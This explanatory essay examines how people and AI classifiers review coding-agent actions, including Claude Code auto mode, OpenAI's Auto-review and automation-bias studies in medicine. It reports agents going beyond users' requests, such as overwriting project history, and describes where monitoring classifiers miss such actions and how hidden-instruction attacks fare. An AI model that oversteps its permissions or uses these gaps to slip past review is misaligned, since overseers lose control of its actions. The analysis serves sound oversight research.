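A programmer gives a coding agent a task, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes or somebody stops it. Some commands can delete work or send private data to strangers, so a common safeguard is for the agent to ask the user first. Anthropic's *permission modes*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a Manual mode that pauses before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The user sees the command and approves or refuses it. When approving, she can often choose not to be asked about similar commands again.

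The user is an approver, because no command runs until she answers. In principle, she goes through all seven steps of a review in a few seconds. Once the prompt appears, she checks which project and machine the command concerns, reads it, works out what it will change, compares that with what she asked for, decides, presses a key and looks at the result. A worksheet could state the design intent as "the user reads every command, knows what it will change, and refuses it if it goes beyond the task."

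### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment on whether people approve dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

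Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent), including 800 that testers had approved, and let through 6 that testers had refused. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

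Anthropic also reported that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from the 93 per cent that its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave in March. Since most commands are harmless, that figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully people read. However, users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. They are evidently willing to say no, although a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject a sound one because she prefers another approach.

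Many users see fewer prompts because they have written allow-rules, which are lines in a settings file that let matching commands run without approval. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands. Anthropic also reports that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, though it is unclear whether those are shares of all users or of those with rules. The two kinds of rule are nearly equivalent, because an agent can write a Python program that does whatever a forbidden command would have done. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, which skips nearly all prompts.

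Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed Codex, the company's coding agent, to run every command beginning with "python". One settings file gave standing permission to start a second copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

### The guidewords applied to a permission prompt

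| Guideword and step | Deviation | A likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| **NO**, notice | The command runs without a prompt, because the user has turned prompts off or written a broad allow-rule | Long jobs stall whenever she leaves her desk |
| **NO**, gather evidence | She approves without reading | Nearly every earlier command was harmless |
| **LESS**, gather evidence | She skims a long command and misses its last part | One line chains several commands together |
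| **PART OF**, gather evidence | She reads the command but does not find out what it will act on | The prompt shows the text and not the effect |
| **OTHER THAN**, identify | She takes a command for the live database to be for the test copy | Two sessions are open in similar windows |
| **MORE**, decide | She studies or refuses harmless commands until the job stalls | She is new to the tool, or something went wrong last week |
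| **EARLY**, decide | She approves a type of command before knowing what the agent will use it for | Allow-rules cover future commands |
| **AS WELL AS**, act | She approves this command and, with it, all similar ones | "Don't ask again" is one of the choices |
| **REVERSE**, act | She approves a plan when she meant to keep planning | One key combination both changes modes and approves plans |
| **LATE**, act | She interrupts after the command has run | She watches the output and not the prompts |

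The current design of Claude Code allows the slip in the REVERSE row. Shift+Tab normally switches to the next permission mode, but when a plan is waiting for an answer, it approves the plan. Anthropic tells users to press Escape before switching modes in that case.

The AS WELL AS row matters more than its position suggests, because one click turns a single approval into a standing one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a Codex prompt for a small text replacement. The command chains several operations, and one of the options is to stop asking about the editing tool inside it. A user who picks that option to get on with her work also approves edits to files she has not yet thought of.

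People often group three of these deviations under "not paying attention". The user may have turned the prompts off (an omitted check), clicked without reading (rubber-stamping), or read the command without learning its target or effect (a partial check). These deviations leave different traces and need different remedies.

Omitted checks are the easiest errors to measure because the settings file records them. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have been made to. Failures in the user's review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the actions had been approved automatically. The reports leave out uneventful sessions, so these counts cannot show how risky it is to turn prompts off. They do show that when review failed, the user had often turned it off in advance. A clearer or more alarming prompt would not have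 helped in those cases because nobody would have seen it. An employer can restrict the settings or limit what the agent can access.

Rubber-stamping is rarely visible in logs, so most of the evidence on it comes from asking people. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim, and 21 per cent said they approve by default. People probably overstate how careful they are in such answers. The 48 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the planted-command experiment, in which one in seven people noticed a clearly dangerous command, although that experiment used different people in a different setting.

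Being careful in general does not seem to stop developers from approving agent actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64 per cent of whom often approved at least one type of action this way. The share was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67 per cent among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70 per cent against 43 per cent). Wu and colleagues suggest that some of the developers who knew of such problems may rely on watching the agent and interrupting it, which is the LATE row. They also point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without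 close review can be reasonable.

Users who try to check a request can still make the wrong decision if they check only part of it. In 31 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, a quarter of the practitioners said they focus on the command or the title, and about a third said they check the named file. Even checking the file would not always be enough in such cases.

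Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether people approve fewer unsafe actions when the approval prompt gives them more information. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each made twelve decisions on cases of this general kind, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55 per cent of the unsafe actions. The figure fell to 43 per cent when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and to 32.5 per cent when it also gave the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. It fell to 24 per cent when the prompt connected those facts and stated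 the consequence of the action, though this last drop could be due to chance.

The extra information took time to read, raising the median decision time from 16 seconds with the plain prompt to 33 with the fullest one. At those rates, a programmer who answers a hundred prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27, which would give her a new reason to turn them off.

The planted-command experiment does not distinguish rubber-stamping from a partial check. Some of the 910 testers who approved a dangerous command never read it, and others may have read it but misjudged what it would do. Most probably did not read it, since the commands were clearly dangerous, but response times would be better evidence.

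### Is habituation the cause?

Researchers most often propose habituation as the cause of approval fatigue. Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. After two hundred inconsequential prompts, a person stops treating the next one as a question. Salerno and colleagues link practitioners' accounts to earlier findings that people look at security warnings less as the warnings are repeated. A third of their respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

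The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is consistent with habituation, but also with other explanations. Each tester saw one planted command, so the percentages compare different people at different points in their sessions rather than tracking any one person's decline. Anthropic's article does not say how the vendor chose when to make the swap. People who reach fifty prompts may be the ones who click fastest, so their haste may explain the long sessions rather than result from them. Tiredness could produce the same pattern, and so could a sensible inference, since someone who has seen fifty harmless commands has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

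The decline also explains only a small part of the failure. If all 1,053 testers had performed at the early rate of 17 per cent, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed more than 870. Testers may have arrived already habituated by years of clicking through dialogs at work, but if so, a break or a shorter session would not restore their attention.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. Another first wrote standing rules (allow, ask or never) for four kinds of action, and so faced about 11 prompts instead of 18. The second group approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions it was asked about, against 40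 per cent in the first group. This suggests that the number of prompts is not the main problem, though the comparison is imperfect because, in the second group, each person's own rules determined which actions came up. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that the matter was under control.

Developers may look less closely as the requests in a session add up, but Wu and colleagues still listed this as a hypothesis for future studies in November 2026. Practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave other reasons for paying less attention. One said there was no way to go through all the requests. Another said that stopping every ten seconds to click defeated the point of a faster tool. Others paid less attention because the agent was working inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can touch only certain files. Varying the look of the prompt might reduce this habituation,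 but it wouldn't help a user who has no time to read, and a user who trusts her sandbox may be right to do so.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

With 1,053 people, chance would move the 13.6 per cent by only about two points either way. The doubts concern what the number measures.

The testers were not working on their own projects. A command that wipes a directory is less alarming when the directory belongs to a research vendor, and people who know they are in a test may assume that commands can't do real damage. Some of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, which suggests that attention depends on what is at stake. The experiment may therefore understate how well programmers protect their own systems. But the testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which ought to have made them more careful.

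The rarity of dangerous commands also matters. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action blocked about 60 per cent of the excessive ones, and Hossain and colleagues' reviewers refused 45 per cent of the unsafe ones with the plainest prompt. But 7 of Yan's 18 actions were excessive and half of Hossain and colleagues' cases were unsafe, whereas each of Anthropic's testers met one planted command in a session that could run past fifty prompts. The studies also differ in their wording, their participants and what counted as a bad action. For example, most of Yan's participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but which posed little danger. So there is no single rate at which people catch bad actions. In ordinary programming, dangerous commands are probably rarer than one per session, which would lower the rate at which people catch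 them.

The experiment also reports the catch rate but not the false-alarm rate, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. In Anthropic's March measurements, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by its employees, so the 89 per cent is unlikely to come from indiscriminate blocking. Still, the comparison would have been fairer if both rates had come from the same sessions.

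Anthropic also has evidence from real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode ones. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those who choose auto mode may do different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would fall even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

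Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was changing the default. It reports that team and enterprise customers who adopt auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests (sets of changes that programmers submit to a project), so it has a commercial reason to want the prompts removed. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click every few steps will not make them safe. But Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, especially about malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

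### What the classifier misses

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without the classifier's review. Every other action first goes through a fast filter, which gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower stage then reconsiders whatever the filter has blocked. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot sway its decision.

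In a test described in Anthropic's March article, the classifier missed 17 per cent, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 per cent, so this result does not conflict with the 11 per cent it missed in August. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6 per cent but blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and Anthropic chose to accept more misses in exchange for far fewer false alarms.

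In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had permitted the action. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the project's history. The August commands were clearly dangerous and required little judgement about permission. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic did, partly because of file edits that the classifier never checks. Whether an action is harmful sometimes depends on what the user meant, as when someone says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name, which may belong to a colleague.

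The classifier's check can also be partial. In Willison's example, a set of instructions tells the agent to fetch model files with a particular program before it runs the tests. If the program is malicious, nothing in the command shows this to a person or a classifier. He concludes that it is better to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm.

The experiment is good evidence that people facing a stream of prompts catch few dangerous commands and that a classifier catches many more of the obvious ones, but it is poor evidence about cases that depend on what the user meant, or about a person who sees three prompts a week and has an hour to think about each. Anthropic seems to recognise these limits. In March it wrote that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and that someone who already approved every action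 carefully would arguably be worse off with it. In August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

That advice is sound only if people review such changes more carefully. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77 per cent said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. But Wu and colleagues' sample included 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, and these developers reported approving six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. High stakes do not seem to produce careful review automatically, so an organisation that follows Anthropic's advice would have to keep high-stakes prompts few, separate them from routine ones and give somebody time to review them.

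### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement in April 2026 from a different starting point. Codex normally works inside a sandbox and asks for approval only when a command has to go outside it. Auto-review sends those requests to a separate AI agent instead of the user. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, describes this as a change of reviewer, because the main agent gets no new permissions.

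Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone, but the reviewing agent approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, which left three questions for a person. The agent's approval rate of 99 per cent is higher than that of Claude Code's human users, but that does not show that the agent failed to read the requests.

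On synthetic test cases, Auto-review denied 90.3 per cent of actions that went too far. It denied 99.3 per cent of attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, but the rate fell to 90.2 per cent when destructive deletion and tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of that drop to cases that were not very serious. They do not report how many of the same cases a person would have caught, so OpenAI has no figure equivalent to the 13.6 per cent.

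The two systems differ in what the reviewing model receives. Auto-review reads the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands, and can look up missing facts. Anthropic withholds those messages and results from its classifier because they can contain hostile instructions and self-serving explanations. As a result, the classifier may lack information about where a job number or a file came from. Both companies warn that their systems offer no guarantees, and Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

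Anthropic commissioned a comparison from the testing company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times each. None succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. These results are weak evidence about how the two reviewers compare, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded in only 0.09 per cent of attempts even with all prompts bypassed, which left the classifier almost nothing to catch. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol with full access succeeded in 19.03 per cent of attempts, so Auto-review appears to have stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

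### What both companies have changed

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced auto mode as a research preview for business teams. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions, unless the user had already chosen another mode. In October Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. By late November, current versions of Claude Code started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, except for organisations set up to comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Anthropic had also added the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode" to the prompt for shell commands in Manual mode, so a user can hand over all later reviews while approving a single command.

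Auto mode also sets aside broad allow-rules, such as one that permits everything run through Python, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Narrow rules still apply. For users who had relied on broad rules, the new default restores a check they had removed.

OpenAI has moved more gradually. Its documentation from May 2026 still lists the user as the default reviewer and Auto-review as a setting. According to *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), a practitioner's account, the 7 August release of Codex added an option that lets users hand approvals to Auto-review without editing the settings file, and removed an older option called "full-auto".

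Both workflows still involve a person, but the person's task has changed. In Claude Code, manual prompts return after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Codex interrupts its work after a similar run of denials. A user can also approve a single action that Auto-review denied, but the reviewing agent examines the retry and may refuse again. Fewer commands now reach the user, and those that do are more likely to deserve a refusal. The user also hasn't been following the work when they arrive, so she has to reconstruct more of it before she can judge them.

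## Clinicians given wrong advice by an AI

Many of the testers who approved a dangerous command had probably never read it. Clinicians who use diagnostic software usually do look at the scan or the patient, and they have the training to disagree with the software's advice. Researchers can therefore give clinicians deliberately wrong advice and count how often they follow it. The method comes from aviation, where it was used about thirty years before the best-known experiment on radiologists.

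### Pilots and students in simulators

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, simulated an engine shutdown and compared crews who used a paper checklist with crews who used electronic ones. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), the automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Seventy-five per cent of the pilots who received this advice followed it, and 25 per cent of those with a paper checklist made the same error. Some pilots would have chosen the wrong engine anyway, so the automation accounts for about 50 of the 75 percentage points. Mosier and colleagues concluded that a checklist which displays the state of the system discourages crews from looking at the system itself.

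Aviation Today (2000) describes another simulation, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, in which pilots received a false message of an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine based on the message alone, but afterwards wrote in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

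These studies did not show whether people miss more problems when they have an automated aid to detect them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with 80 students, who steered towards a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions on which button to press. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid could be wrong. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

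According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 per cent.

The students underrated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. This counts against the theory that automation bias comes simply from overestimating a machine's reliability. Skitka prefers the explanation that people save effort when they can. Consistent with this, students who felt they could leave responsibility for the gauges to the aid made more errors of both kinds. Beliefs still had some influence, because students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions followed fewer of them.

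### Wrong suggestions in mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every mammogram. Its suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

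| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well with correct suggestions, so experience made a noticeable difference only when the advice was bad. Inexperienced radiologists were also especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. In a screening clinic, that error would tend to cause unnecessary further tests, while following a suggestion that was too low could lead to a missed cancer.

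The order of the sets matters because the first ten suggestions gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. If it had been wrong on the second or third mammogram, they might have discounted it from then on. This order is realistic because hospitals rarely introduce a tool as unreliable, and most of its early output will probably be right.

The 30 per cent error rate in the second set is much less realistic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, notes that it far exceeds the error rate of systems in clinical use. It is unclear which way this distorts the results. Radiologists who noticed several bad suggestions may have followed later ones less readily than a radiologist who meets one in several hundred. But their readings did not affect any patient, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

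Overall accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong. The inexperienced group's results imply that they would rate about 62 per cent of mammograms correctly when 30 per cent of the AI's suggestions are wrong. If only 5 per cent were wrong and the group responded to suggestions as they did in the experiment, they would rate about 77 per cent correctly. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but it does not estimate how much accuracy a clinic would lose.

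Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions either, a limitation that the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 80 per cent of those 12 mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 60 percentage points. If the 12 were hard and they would have rated only 50 per cent correctly, the drop was 30 points.

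### What clinicians would have done without the advice

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI falsely marked harmless variations in the vessels as aneurysms. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. With the false marks, the number fell to 7. It fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group had only three readers, so one expert who was unusually unwilling to follow the AI could account for much of the difference between groups.

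An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews tested automation omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers caught a median of 71 per cent unaided but only 39 per cent with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so the finding has the same limitation as the 30 per cent error rate in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

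A clinician can also make the same mistake as an AI without being influenced by it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases the researchers had chosen to be difficult. In 140 consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it produced the same kind of suggestions, but the doctor could not see them.

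When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong and visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57 per cent). When the suggestion was wrong but hidden, the diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40 per cent). Doctors would probably have made most of the matching diagnoses without seeing the suggestion, so the 57 per cent figure alone overstates how often they followed bad advice. The difference of about 17 points was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight benefit to a 37-point harm.

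The same doctors did better overall with the assistant. They named the right condition among up to three diagnoses in an estimated 75 per cent of consultations, compared with 62 per cent without it. The share of consultations in which their first diagnosis was right rose from 48 to 57 per cent, but this could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took about 11 per cent longer. Doctors working without it could not use any reference material, which favoured the assistant in the comparison. The paper lists the assistant's manufacturer among its authors' affiliations.

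Most of the benefit came from the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points. In the easiest quarter, it fell by 8. Part of this pattern comes from the analysis itself, because the researchers ranked difficulty by how well the unaided doctors had done. A case on which those doctors were unlucky would look hard and leave plenty of room for improvement, while accuracy could only fall on a case they all got right. Still, an assistant that keeps displaying alternatives could plausibly do some harm when the diagnosis is obvious.

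### Unsafe doses in intensive care

Doctors resisted bad advice much better in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put 38 physicians in a mock ward with a mannequin, a bedside monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter who played the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, first alone and then after seeing an AI recommendation. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe for each physician. Finally, the physicians said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

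The physicians stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations. The paper's summary gives 92 per cent because it also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. Including them seems reasonable if the senior doctor arrives before the drug is given.

Several features of the study probably helped the physicians. The unsafe doses were extreme, so they were easier to recognise than a mammogram suggestion one category off. The physicians had also just committed to their own dose, were under no time pressure, and knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively on patients. Physicians on a busy ward would have few of these advantages.

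The physicians also stopped 29 per cent of the safe recommendations, so the 83 per cent rate for unsafe ones partly reflects a general readiness to reject advice. In the study, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. If only 50 in every 1,000 were unsafe, physicians who behaved the same way would stop about 42 of those 50 and about 276 of the 950 safe ones, so 87 per cent of their interventions would concern safe advice. Not all of these would be errors, because nobody knows the best dose for a patient with sepsis and the physicians' own first prescriptions varied widely.

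### X-rays read with a poor AI

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), correct AI advice helped participants more than wrong advice harmed them. The participants, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, each judged whether three X-ray examinations, drawn at random from a set of 21, showed anything wrong. They first saw the images alone, then a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and then the AI's verdict and its confidence as a percentage. The AI had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

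The participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, though the fall was not statistically significant.

The participants' low initial accuracy explains some of this. Before any feedback, they were right about 52 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, which is close to guessing. Rainey and colleagues point to the viewing conditions, and 43 per cent of the participants were using a phone. People who are nearly guessing have more to gain from good advice, and less to lose from bad advice, than people who are usually right. The participants had also done worse on the examinations that the AI got right (49 per cent) than on those it got wrong (62 per cent). The AI therefore tended to be right where they needed help, which a hospital cannot count on.

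### Doctors who consult a language model

Wrong advice from a language model also harms physicians' reasoning, but these trials show that physicians can fail to benefit from correct advice too. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians may have asked it poor questions, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

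Jovchevski and colleagues discuss algorithm aversion, in which people discount an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it performs better than they do. A reviewer can therefore trust a system too much in one case and too little in the next, and a campaign against automation bias could make undertrust more common.

Sánchez suggests that the result depends on how easy the advice is to check. If software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at the spot. If a language model proposes a diagnosis, checking it may take the doctor almost as much reasoning as reaching one without help. No trial has tested this directly, but it would explain why doctors with a better adviser did not improve much.

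In a second trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received language-model suggestions on six cases. For one group, the researchers put clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the group given error-free suggestions. The training therefore did not prevent the harm, but the trial cannot show whether it reduced the harm, because there was no untrained group for comparison.

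*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors do change their minds when the advice is good. Fifty physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered four questions, and could revise each answer after consulting GPT-4. The average score rose by about the same amount whether the patient in the video was a white man (from 47 to 65 per cent) or a Black woman (from 63 to 80 per cent).

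This result is consistent with the experiments with wrong advice. The researchers randomised the patient in the video and gave all the physicians access to GPT-4. They planted no errors in its answers, so a doctor who accepted every answer could have improved as much as one who checked them. The study also used only one case. It is good evidence against the idea that doctors ignore computers, but it provides little evidence about whether they can tell good advice from bad.

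GPT-4 is several generations old, so the 92 per cent it scored alone is weak evidence about current models. The trials' findings on how doctors respond to advice are more likely to remain true.

### Experience, training and explanations

Experience seems to protect people who read images, but the evidence from other kinds of work is mixed. In the radiography study, students reported changing their minds in 33 per cent of their responses to the AI's verdict, compared with 19 per cent for qualified radiographers. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and the radiographers' by 4.3. In the intensive-care study, senior physicians stopped barely more unsafe doses than juniors, and the juniors asked for a second opinion far more often (70 per cent against 28 per cent). Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors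 than inexperienced ones, possibly because they had spent more hours with automation that worked.

Skitka tested training and instructions in a second experiment, with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce commission errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or giving the student a partner who also watched the screen. Students whose training described automation bias and the errors it causes followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but this training had no effect on omission errors. The result partly qualifies Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias, although the students trained about the bias still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

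In an article by the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Later results give some reason to doubt the first two suggestions. Rainey and colleagues' AI gave one of its wrong answers with 99.3 per cent confidence, which would mislead anyone who used the number to decide when to check. On examinations with an abnormality, the AI's heatmaps lowered users' accuracy from about 66 to 58 per cent. Accuracy then rose to 72 per cent when users saw the AI's verdict.

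Festor and colleagues displayed four kinds of explanation beside each recommendation and recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. The physicians looked at the AI's screen more when the advice was unsafe, but they paid no more attention to the explanations. They also did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more. They may already have known enough to reject the advice without an explanation. An explanation would matter more to someone who was unsure, but few of the unsafe doses in this study were subtle enough to cause doubt.

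It is also unclear how much of automation bias is specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Outside medicine, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, found a difference when they asked 295 people to tell real faces from synthetic ones using guidance that was right half the time. Among those who thought the guidance came from AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI did worse, but trust in humans made no difference among those who thought it came from humans.

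### Which step failed

Most of these experiments recorded only the final decision. The guidewords can still describe what went wrong, but some errors can be matched to a guideword with much more certainty than others.

| What happened | Guideword and step | Basis for the assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Crews shut down the wrong engine on a checklist's advice (Mosier and colleagues) | **NO**, gather evidence | Fairly firm: the checklist gave crews a substitute for reading the instruments |
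| Students missed events that the aid did not announce (Skitka) | **NO**, notice | Firm: a miss meant no response of any kind |
| Students obeyed instructions that the gauges contradicted (Skitka) | **NO**, gather evidence or compare | Uncertain: the gauges were on the same screen, but the students may not have looked |
| Radiologists adopted a wrong category (Dratsch and colleagues) | **REVERSE**, compare, or **LESS**, decide | Uncertain: they may have seen the image differently or deferred despite what they saw |
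| Readers missed cancers that the AI had not marked (eye-tracking study) | **LESS**, gather evidence | Firm: they looked at the cancers less |
| Doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as a visible suggestion (Cusacovich and colleagues) | **AS WELL AS**, gather evidence | Weak: suggestions appeared during the questioning, but many matches were coincidence |
| Physicians let an unsafe dose through (Festor and colleagues) | **REVERSE**, decide | Fairly firm: they had already assessed the patient and chosen a dose |
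| Physicians stopped a safe dose (Festor and colleagues) | **MORE**, decide | Fairly firm, if the dose was acceptable |
| Heatmaps lowered accuracy on abnormal X-rays (Rainey and colleagues) | **AS WELL AS**, gather evidence | Firm: the drop came before the AI gave its verdict |
| Physicians gained little from an accurate model (GPT-4 trial) | **MORE**, decide | Conjecture: they may have dismissed correct suggestions |

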